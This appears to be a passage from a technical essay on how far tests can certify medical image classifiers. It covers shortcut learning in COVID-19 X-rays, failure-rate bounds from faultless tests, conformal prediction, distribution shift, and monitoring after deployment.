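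Some shortcuts are not confined to one region of an image. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* blacked out everything except the lungs before training and testing, and results on one dataset stayed the same. The paper concludes that the networks were using overall differences in contrast or noise. One of them detected 80% of the COVID-19 cases in that dataset but only 43% in another. A map of the image areas that influenced such a network could highlight only the lungs, which would give a radiologist no reason to object.

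### Revealing a fault and certifying its absence

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these findings and still argue that an explanation is useful if it sometimes reveals a fault, even if it can never certify that a model has none. One faithful map that highlights a hospital marker is enough to show that the model uses markers. Even after a hundred maps that highlight the lung, the model might rely on something else in the next image.

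The evidence supports this reply for shortcuts that are visible, confined to one place and familiar to the person looking. Maps led researchers to the laterality markers in COVID-19 X-rays. Sourget and colleagues found with SHAP that a network was detecting enlarged hearts from pacemakers, which are more common in patients with this condition but do not cause it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, maps highlighted annotations on the images. Cropping the images to the lungs made the models slightly worse on NHS patients, which the paper attributes to the loss of those annotations. But when Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs, SHAP highlighted the edges of the images for no reason they could see, so the maps gave them little to act on.

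A suspicious map is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it is flawed, because maps can also highlight a tag when the network is sound. If a map of the hospital's X-ray model highlights a marker, the hospital should cover the marker and run the model again. The prediction may hardly change, which would suggest that the model doesn't rely on the marker.

It is far harder to certify that a model uses no shortcuts. If a marker appears in 1% of images, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen maps has only an 18% chance of seeing it even once. Reading more maps would help with rare markers but not with blur, contrast or the size of the optic disc, which can affect predictions without making a map look wrong. An average alignment score can't rule out shortcuts either. At best it certifies how often the maps agree with the marked regions, and a model can score high on this and still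 fail at another hospital.

A trust score should therefore not let good explanations make up for weak results elsewhere. A map that highlights the lung is only a weak reason for confidence, though one that highlights the wrong thing is a good reason to investigate. Developers still present good maps as grounds for trust. *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026) says that its model's focus on diseased areas can increase doctors' trust in it. The paper also reports that the model sometimes attends to points outside the anatomy, perhaps as a shortcut, though this did not hurt its test results. This second finding is more useful, because the developers can cover those points and see whether the answers change.

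## What a finite test can certify

Reliability engineers, who assess the software in aircraft, trains and power plants, want an upper bound, at a stated level of confidence, on how often a system will fail on the inputs it receives in use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) therefore requires test cases that statistically represent those inputs. For the X-ray model, the test cases would be a random sample of the hospital's own images. The hospital can count every wrong diagnosis as a failure or only the dangerous ones, such as missed cases of pneumonia.

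### Tests without an error

Suppose the model fails on a share ε of the hospital's images. The chance that it gets n randomly chosen images all right is (1 − ε)^n. If this chance is 5% or less, a model that bad would almost certainly have made an error, so a faultless test rules it out with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − ε)^n = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless tests needed |
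|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of faultless tests needed to rule out a failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. After 45 images with no errors, the hospital can rule out only failure rates above 6.4%, so the model could still get about one diagnosis in 16 wrong.

The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a passing model is better than 1%. That probability also depends on how likely the model was to be that good before the test.

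Good models often fail this test too. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 images right. The hospital can allow one error if it uses 473 images, but it has to decide this in advance. If it plans to use 299 images but extends the test to 473 after seeing one error, a model with a failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

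To bound the share of pneumonia cases that the model misses, the hospital can count only patients who have pneumonia. If one patient in ten has it, finding 299 of them takes about 3,000 images.

### Margins of error for trust scores

An averaged trust score also needs a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for the average of any n independent numbers between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the margin is

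√(ln(40) / (2n)),

which is ±0.027 for 2,500 images. NetTrustScore is an average of this kind, and two of the four networks in its original test, MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2, differed by only 0.010. On their own, the two scores therefore do not establish which network would do better on new photographs.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores, so the real uncertainty is usually smaller. If the scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.3, the normal approximation would give a margin of ±0.012 for each network. For the difference between two networks tested on separate sets of images, the margin would be ±0.017, still wider than the gap.

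But all four networks classified the same photographs, which allows a paired comparison. A blurred photograph probably lowers both networks' scores, so subtracting one score from the other, image by image, removes much of the effect of shared difficulty. If the two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for the difference shrinks to ±0.007, and a gap of 0.010 would be convincing. That gap would no longer be convincing if the correlation were below about 0.64. Readers can't work out the correlation from the published averages, so anyone comparing models on one test set should report a margin for the difference as well as for each score.

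Ralinirina and colleagues give intervals for their Trust Scores, such as 0.722 to 0.734 for the neural network with SHAP. They used the bootstrap, which recomputes a score on random resamples of the data, but with only ten resamples. On average, the full range of ten values contains only 82% of the values that further resamples would produce, so ten are too few for a 95% interval. No number of resamples would have revealed the reversed fidelity formula, because an interval shows only how much a score varies and can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

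### Reused tests, selected models and dependent images

All these bounds assume that the developer did not use the test images to build or choose the model. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, and the models err independently. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-image test, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer tells a hospital only about a model that passed, the hospital will have far too much confidence in it.

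If the developer discloses all 20 models, dividing the permitted 5% by 20 restores the guarantee, even if the models tend to make the same errors. The number of faultless tests required rises only from 299 to 597, and would be 986 for 1,000 models.

Reuse is more damaging when the developer can see the test images. Someone who studies the errors, repairs the model and runs the same 299 images again will eventually pass, perhaps with a model that has only memorised them. The hospital can prevent this by keeping the images secret and telling the developer only "pass" or "fail". If it also allows only 20 attempts, 597 images are again enough, because a "fail" does not reveal which images caused it.

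Dependence between images reduces the evidence they provide. If 299 images come from 60 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the hospital has closer to 60 independent tests than 299. Sixty tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 4.9%. Sampling one image per patient removes this dependence, though patients from the same ward or scanner may still resemble one another.

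### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below 0.01%. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

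Butler and Finelli found that testing is much quicker when a system receives inputs rarely and a computer can run them quickly. A classifier can process thousands of stored images in an hour, but they also point out that the tester has to determine whether each answer is correct. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, a hospital would need about three billion X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

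Another idea is to let three separately built programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli reply that verifying the independence would take just as much testing. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. This surely applies to classifiers too, since an unclear X-ray is likely to mislead several models at once.

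Littlewood and Strigini also show that if a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge of it can give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Claiming a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure would therefore require 10⁹ faultless hours, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust the system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

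Finite tests can still be useful for an X-ray model that a hospital would accept with a 1% failure rate. These limits matter more for classifiers that help control vehicles.

### Adding prior knowledge

If testing alone is not enough, an assessor can add what they know about how the model was built. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) instead applies conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, based on evidence from the network's design, training and verification. The method then gives the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit this belief.

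Suppose the hospital has prior confidence a that the X-ray model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and wants 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive a formula for binary classifiers that guarantees, after n faultless tests, a confidence of

a × 0.999^n / (a × 0.999^n + (1 − a) × 0.99^n).

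In the worst case, the model is either a good one that fails exactly 0.1% of the time or a bad one that fails just over 1% of the time, because these are the hardest to tell apart.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Faultless tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

With a prior confidence of 95%, the hospital would need no tests. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it uses the stated belief unchanged. A certificate based on this method should therefore include that belief and show how the result changes if the belief is weaker. Salako and Muhammad recommend such a sensitivity analysis when several values of a are defensible.

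A single error can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. Suppose the prior confidence is 90% and the model passes 83 tests but gets the next image wrong. Under one of the permitted priors, a good model has a failure rate of practically zero, so the error rules out that the model is good. If the hospital can justify assuming that no good model has a failure rate below 0.01%, it can regain 95% confidence after 455 more tests without an error.

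Knowing what kind of error occurred can make the recovery even harder. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a safety monitor for a self-driving car makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. An assessor who knows whether it was a false alarm or a miss needs about 10¹³ further correct classifications, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who knows only that an error occurred. The better-informed assessor has to consider that a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error. Ignoring the kind of error when it is known would make the claim far too optimistic here, so an assessor can't assume that leaving out such details is cautious.

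Salako and Muhammad also consider tests in which each outcome may depend on the one before. If the assessor has any doubt that the outcomes are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the model passes more tests without an error, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without errors could come from a long stretch of easy conditions, during which even a bad model would rarely fail.

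Applying test results to changed conditions requires a further assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lets an assessor state how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. In its example, 1,000 faultless runs in the old conditions replace only about 120 in the new. With no old runs and 200 new ones, the paper reports a guaranteed confidence of 84.4%, but a prior that satisfies all its constraints gives 82.7%, so even the figure of 120 may be too generous.

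### Weighting tests by use

An operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input in use. Suppose the X-ray model misclassifies 2% of standard images and 10% of images taken at the bedside. If bedside images make up 10% of the test set but 40% of the images in use, the measured failure rate will be 2.8%, but the rate in use will be 5.2%. The hospital can correct for this by estimating the failure rate for each kind of image and weighting the results by the profile.

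In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this on a much finer scale. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each of which should have only one true label. They then sample points in each cell, measure how often the classifier gets them wrong, and weight that error rate by how likely an input is to fall in the cell.

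For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this method estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with a test error of 8.5%. The higher figure is not necessarily a better estimate of the failure rate in use, because the basic version of the method assumes that the available data is a random sample of the inputs in use, which would already make the test error an unbiased estimate. The extra failures come from altered images around the real ones, and the method assumes that all small alterations are equally likely. That assumption may suit random noise but not changes in lighting or angle. The estimate was also based on only the 23,000 most probable cells and was reported without a confidence bound.

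They did give bounds for simpler data. For an artificial set of points in a square, they estimated a failure rate of 0.4891%, with an upper bound of 0.4899%. But with the published variance of 0.000004, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88%. The published bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, so it is unclear how tight the bound is.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, develop the method further and make it part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. They start with the risk allowed for the whole system and work down to the failure rate its classifier must achieve. The bound can then be compared with that required rate, which matters because a 1% failure rate may be low enough for one system and dangerous in another.

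A weighted average can still conceal poor performance in some situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for a component whose performance depends on its surroundings, such as a camera system that fails more often in heavy rain. They keep a separate estimate for each situation, with its uncertainty, and then weight the estimates to get an overall one. Their simplified example has eight situations, one for each combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night.

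A separate guarantee for each situation requires many more tests. If 299 faultless tests are spread evenly over eight situations, each situation gets about 37, which rules out only failure rates above 7.8%. Ruling out failure rates above 1% in all eight at once, with 95% confidence overall, takes 505 faultless tests per situation, or 4,040 in total.

### A guarantee for the average patient

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. The model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The method works with any classifier and needs only a calibration set of labelled images that the developers did not use in training.

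1. For each calibration image, subtract the probability the model gives to the true class from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. Put the n results in order. For a 95% guarantee, take as the threshold the one whose position is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new image, return every class for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

With the ten X-rays from the first section and a guarantee of 80%, the position is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The ninth-lowest result is 0.92, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.08. An image with a 0.95 probability of pneumonia gets only the answer "pneumonia". An image with a probability of 0.70 gets both answers, which tells the doctor nothing. The sets are so often uninformative because the model was overconfident on the three healthy patients it misdiagnosed. A 95%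 guarantee needs at least 19 results. It can't be used with these ten because the required position is 11.

The guarantee holds because the new image is equally likely to take any place in the order when it comes from the same source as the calibration images. With ten calibration images, it therefore has at least a 9 in 11 chance, or about 82%, of being among the nine lowest. This is true even if the model is poor or its probabilities are not calibrated.

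However, the probability is an average over all the patients who might arrive. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a method with 95% coverage overall could have 0% coverage for patients under 25, as long as it does better for everyone else. For a less extreme case, suppose 50 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients are children.

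| Group | Patients | Right answer in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Adults | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The hospital has exactly the coverage it was promised, but two children in five get a set that leaves out the right diagnosis. The same can happen with accuracy, NetTrustScore or any other average over patients.

Barber and colleagues explain that the ideal guarantee, which would hold for every patient given their age, symptoms and everything else in the record, is impossible unless the method makes assumptions about the data or gives useless answers. If the features are continuous, the calibration set will almost never contain anyone exactly like the new patient, and such patients could differ from those with similar records. For numerical predictions, such as a fall in blood pressure, this guarantee would require ranges of infinite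 average length. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes newer methods that improve coverage for particular kinds of patient in practice but still aim to guarantee only average coverage.

A compromise is to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of patients. One way to do this is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because if more than 5% of the sets in such a group were wrong, that group alone would push the overall error rate above 0.5%. But this makes the sets much larger for everyone, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. To protect groups as small as the children in the example, the hospital would need 99.75% coverage overall and at least 399 calibration images. Many of the sets would then contain both diagnoses.

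Guarantees for groups are easier to obtain if the hospital names the groups in advance. It can calibrate separately on images of children, which requires at least 19 such images for a 95% guarantee and many more for a stable threshold. Barber and colleagues also analyse guarantees for groups of similar patients, and find that how difficult these are to obtain depends on how complex the permitted groups are. A patient in an unnamed group still has only the average guarantee.

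## Whether a score still holds on different data

The bounds in the previous section assume that the test images come from the same source as the images the model will classify in use. Suppose a company sells the X-ray model to two new hospitals whose images look the same. At both, one image in five has a faint shadow, and the model always labels these images "pneumonia". At the first hospital, the patients with the shadow have pneumonia. The second hospital is near a quarry, and the shadow there is old scarring from dust. On all other images, the model is right 95% of the time at both hospitals.

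The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 96% at the first hospital and 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% at the second. But no calculation on the unlabelled images can distinguish the hospitals, even with a million images from each. Average confidence, explanation stability and the average of Jiang's distance ratio are all the same at both, so any estimate of accuracy must be the same too. An estimate of 86% would be off by ten percentage points at each hospital, and a certificate valid at both can't guarantee more than 76%. Even 76% is safe only because we assumed that the other images have the same diagnoses at both hospitals.

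Prediction sets have the same problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that if a method has no labels from the new data and must meet its coverage target for every class in two such cases, its sets will be larger than necessary in at least one of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if a further assumption fixes how likely each diagnosis is for each image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier for the new hospital, so estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

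Either of two common assumptions would provide what is missing, but they can give different answers. Suppose half the patients at the old hospital had pneumonia. A shadow appeared on the images of 90% of these patients and 30% of the others, so a model that predicted pneumonia whenever it found a shadow was 80% accurate. At a new hospital, 78% of images have a shadow, up from 60% at the old one.

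| Assumption | Patients with pneumonia at the new hospital | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow is as likely to mean pneumonia as before (covariate shift) | 61% | 78% |
| Pneumonia is more common but looks the same as before (label shift) | 80% | 86% |

The images are consistent with both rows. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no method can be right under both assumptions.

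### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works. It uses only the model's confidence.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled images from the old source.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of those images with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
3. On unlabelled images from the new source, take the share with confidence above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

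The model was right on seven of the ten X-rays in the first section, and seven have a confidence of at least 0.90, so a threshold of 0.85 puts the same share of images above it as the model got right. If 60% of a new hospital's images have a confidence above 0.85, the estimated accuracy there is 60%. The method estimates the number of errors but doesn't identify which images the model got wrong. Of the ten X-rays, the model was wrong on three of the seven above the threshold and right on all three below it.

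The method assumes that the share of images below the threshold still matches the error rate on the new data. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple setting where a model uses one dependable feature and one shortcut, and only the strength of the shortcut changes. If the dependable feature's range also narrows, the estimate can be too high. The estimate would be the same at the two hospitals with the shadow, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

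In 2022 tests, the estimate was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs, compared with 6.0 for an estimate based on average confidence. The first estimate's errors were much larger when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of object within familiar classes. On one such collection, of non-living things, the first estimate was off by an average of 20 points, though the one based on average confidence was off by 30.

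*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 datasets, checking whether each method ranked a set of models in the same order as their true accuracy on the new data. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. The table shows Garg's method and two others. "Agreement" is based on how often models give the same answer, and "dispersion" is based on how far apart the predicted classes are in a model's internal features.

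| New data | Garg's threshold | Agreement | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet-style photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.323 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 0.806 | 0.818 | −0.850 |

No method in the table works on all four datasets, and a developer without labels would not know which one to use. Eight of the ten methods had a rank correlation below 0.5 on the chest X-ray test. This test is unusually severe because it includes only patients who are both female and ill, but a hospital needs to know how often a model misses disease in women. Yu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts make models overconfident about some groups of people, which would mislead methods that rely on confidence.

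### When accuracy carries over

One reason for optimism is that real data rarely changes in the worst possible way. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to the neural networks of the time, and plotted each model's accuracy on the old data source against its accuracy on a new one. When they stretched both scales to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the points often lay almost on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models on ImageNet and a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% for 162 models on satellite images from later years.

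With such a line, the best model on the old data will probably also be the best on the new data, which helps a hospital choose between models. But models were usually less accurate on the new data. To predict a model's new score from its old one, the hospital would have to know where the line is, and that takes labelled images from the new source. It could use those images to test the model directly.

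The relation can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images. They corrupted each training label with probability 0.5 and made the region in the image a misleading clue to the label. Among networks that had memorised all their training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the old data tended to have lower accuracy on the new data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less strongly, when the networks had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for example because training had stopped early.

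Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to networks memorising wrong labels. A wrong label conflicts with the relevant features, so a network has to use irrelevant ones to reproduce it. Using irrelevant features does little harm on the old data but can cause wrong predictions when those features change. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on the old data but lowered it on the new data, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment corrupted half the labels, which is extreme, so it does not suggest that reversals are common.

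Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a reversal in chest X-rays without adding any noise, reported in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to tell X-rays with a medical finding from those without one, using images from four sources, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the original four sources and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images from the fifth source, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original sources tended to be less accurate on this subset. The patients in it more often had conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

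The negative correlation is less surprising than it looks, because an algorithm searched for a subset of images that would produce one. To guard against a chance result, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Randomly chosen subsets still had strong positive correlations, and the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero.

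For overall accuracy on the new images to rise while accuracy on 55,000 of them falls, the average gain on the other 16,433 must be more than three times the average loss on the 55,000. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation does not establish this, because it describes a tendency across many models, not the rank of the best one. A hospital should still check results for separate groups of patients before it picks the model with the highest average.

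*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines come from the choice of test data. Most of the popular benchmarks it examined lack the kind of change that would make a shortcut harmful, so a model that relies on shortcuts can do well on them. This would explain why the optimistic results are so consistent, and why they offer little reassurance to a hospital whose markers or scanners differ from the developer's.

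### A shortcut in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained networks to detect COVID-19 with positive images from one source and negative images from another. To study the effect of this, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* put together a similar dataset. Its negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, and its positive images from a collection of 408 taken from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

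The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They had learned to use the laterality markers as one clue. In one pair of images, replacing the marker on the negative image with the one from the positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds by about 280. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top of one negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700.

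Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from sources in the same region, still did well on held-out images from those sources and poorly on the first dataset. A test at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the same shortcut works there. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could rely on it and still do fairly well on the new images.

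Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a classifier can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

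### Equal test scores, different models

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave, who co-led the COVID-19 study, explains that developers usually published only the instructions for building their models. Because training involves chance, the same instructions can produce a range of models, so the researchers built and examined hundreds of models.

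*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the original source but behave differently elsewhere. For example, one X-ray model might rely on the lungs and another on both the lungs and a hospital marker. If the marker is as reliable as the lungs in the test set, both models can be 95% accurate, and that score doesn't show which one will fail at a hospital with different markers. Explanations may not show this either, since Bang and colleagues found that alignment did not predict how well networks transferred to a new task.

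Models that are equally accurate on one dataset can differ widely on another. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on new samples from those hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to about 95% at another hospital. Much of the variation remained when they averaged each type of model's results over ten training runs, so it was not only due to luck in training.

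Comparing two models on unlabelled images can show that some of their answers are wrong. Suppose two X-ray models disagree on 30% of a new hospital's images. If there are only two possible answers, one model must be wrong on each of those images, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement is less informative because both models might make the same mistake, such as calling every shadow pneumonia at the hospital near the quarry.

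Underspecification also means that a certificate for one version of a network may not cover a retrained version. The retrained network may get the same score on the old test set and still behave differently at other hospitals, so the developer should repeat the tests there.

### What can still be promised

A guarantee for new data is possible if we can limit how far the data may differ from the old. Miller and colleagues cite a standard bound:

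|accuracy on old data − accuracy on new data| ≤ d.

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same event. An event can involve both the image and the diagnosis, such as "an image with the shadow from a patient with pneumonia". If a faultless test has certified a failure rate below 1% and d is at most 0.02, the failure rate on the new data is below 3%. The same bound holds for NetTrustScore and any other average of numbers between 0 and 1.

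For the two hospitals with the shadow, d is 0.20, because the event in the example has a probability of 20% at one and 0% at the other. Their accuracies differ by exactly 20 points, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. The distance would appear to be zero from the images alone, so a limit on d has to come from something else, such as medical knowledge about the patients or a sample of diagnoses.

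Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. Their algorithms receive labelled training data and unlabelled new data. They either return a classifier with a guarantee for the new data or refuse. Such an algorithm has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error rate on the new data is at most a chosen level ε.
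- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it does not refuse.

The second condition rules out an algorithm that always refuses. One of their methods computes the averages, over the new data, of single features and of products of up to k features. It refuses if these averages differ too much from what the training distribution predicts. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign to choose the class. Another method, for linear rules, considers every rule that is still plausible after training and accepts only if few of the new inputs fall where those rules disagree.

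This is consistent with the two-hospital argument because the first condition assumes that a single rule of the chosen type gives the right labels for both the old and the new data. Without that assumption, the error guarantee grows with λ, the smallest total error that any one rule of that type makes on the two sources. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose the training data comes from the first hospital and the new data from the one near the quarry. Any rule that is right about the shadow at one hospital is wrong about it at the other, so λ is at least 0.20. The algorithm would probably accept because the images match, but the guaranteed limit on its error rate would be high.

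The original results cover fairly simple classifiers, such as linear rules and decision trees, and particular training distributions, such as the normal distribution. The computation needed for the moment check also grows quickly. With 100 features and products of up to four of them, it requires about 4.6 million averages. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks that predict numbers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a version that must accept small changes in the inputs.

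Refusing to return any classifier is drastic if only a few images are unusual. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn an algorithm of this kind into one that rejects only some of the new inputs, as in selective classification. But these algorithms train their own classifiers, so a hospital can't use them to certify a network it has already bought.

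### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the hospital can keep recomputing its scores, and those that don't need diagnoses are available immediately. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates the error rates of radar detectors as conditions change, and most of the estimates from its preferred method are within 0.1 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not to confirm a failure rate below 1%. The method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference, so a change in how common each class is could make its estimates less accurate.

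A fall in average confidence does not show that accuracy has fallen, because the model may be just as accurate but less confident. Accuracy could also drop by 20 points while average confidence stayed the same, if dust from a new quarry gradually changed what the shadow meant.

A fall in a score that uses diagnoses, such as NetTrustScore, is better evidence, but it can have several causes. If the hospital starts taking more images at the bedside, where the model in the earlier example made more errors, the overall score falls even though the model performs as well as before on each type of image. Patients are worse served on average, and the hospital should improve the model on bedside images or send those images to a radiologist rather than look for a new fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on estimating performance without labels makes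 strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It studies the harder case where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

A score can also fall by chance. If a hospital runs a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

The most direct check is to have radiologists diagnose a random sample of recent images without seeing the model's answers. In a sample of 50, we would expect about 2 errors at the first hospital and 12 at the one near the quarry, so even a small labelled sample can reveal a difference in error rates that unlabelled images cannot, however many there are. The sample should include images on which the model was confident, since a change like the one in the shadow can cause confident errors. Even with regular sampling, rare inputs can trigger behaviour that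 no ordinary test reveals.

A guarantee for each diagnosis requires more labels. Han and colleagues give a procedure for setting the thresholds of prediction sets from a labelled sample of the new data. To cover each diagnosis at least 95% of the time, with 95% confidence overall, the procedure needs at least 86 images of each before it can give informative answers. With fewer images of a diagnosis, it keeps its guarantee by including that diagnosis in every set. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the radiologists would have to label about 860 images to get 86 that show it.

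## Whether people and certifiers decide better with one number

Suppose a doctor who diagnoses 80% of X-rays correctly works with a model that is right on 90%, and the two make their errors independently. When they disagree, the model is right 69% of the time. A doctor who knows only the two accuracy rates should accept the model's answer in every disagreement, and will then be right on 90% of the images, the same as the model alone. To beat the model, the doctor has to know which of its answers to reject. A model-level trust score can't show this because it is the same for every image.

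The score can still help a doctor who knows which images are hard. Suppose the doctor feels sure about half the images and is right on 95% of them, but is right on only 65% of the rest, while the model is right on 90% of each half. Using the doctor's answers for the first half and the model's for the second gives 92.5% accuracy, better than either alone. People do tend to keep their own answer when they feel sure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's advice was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. This improves decisions only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they feel sure about.

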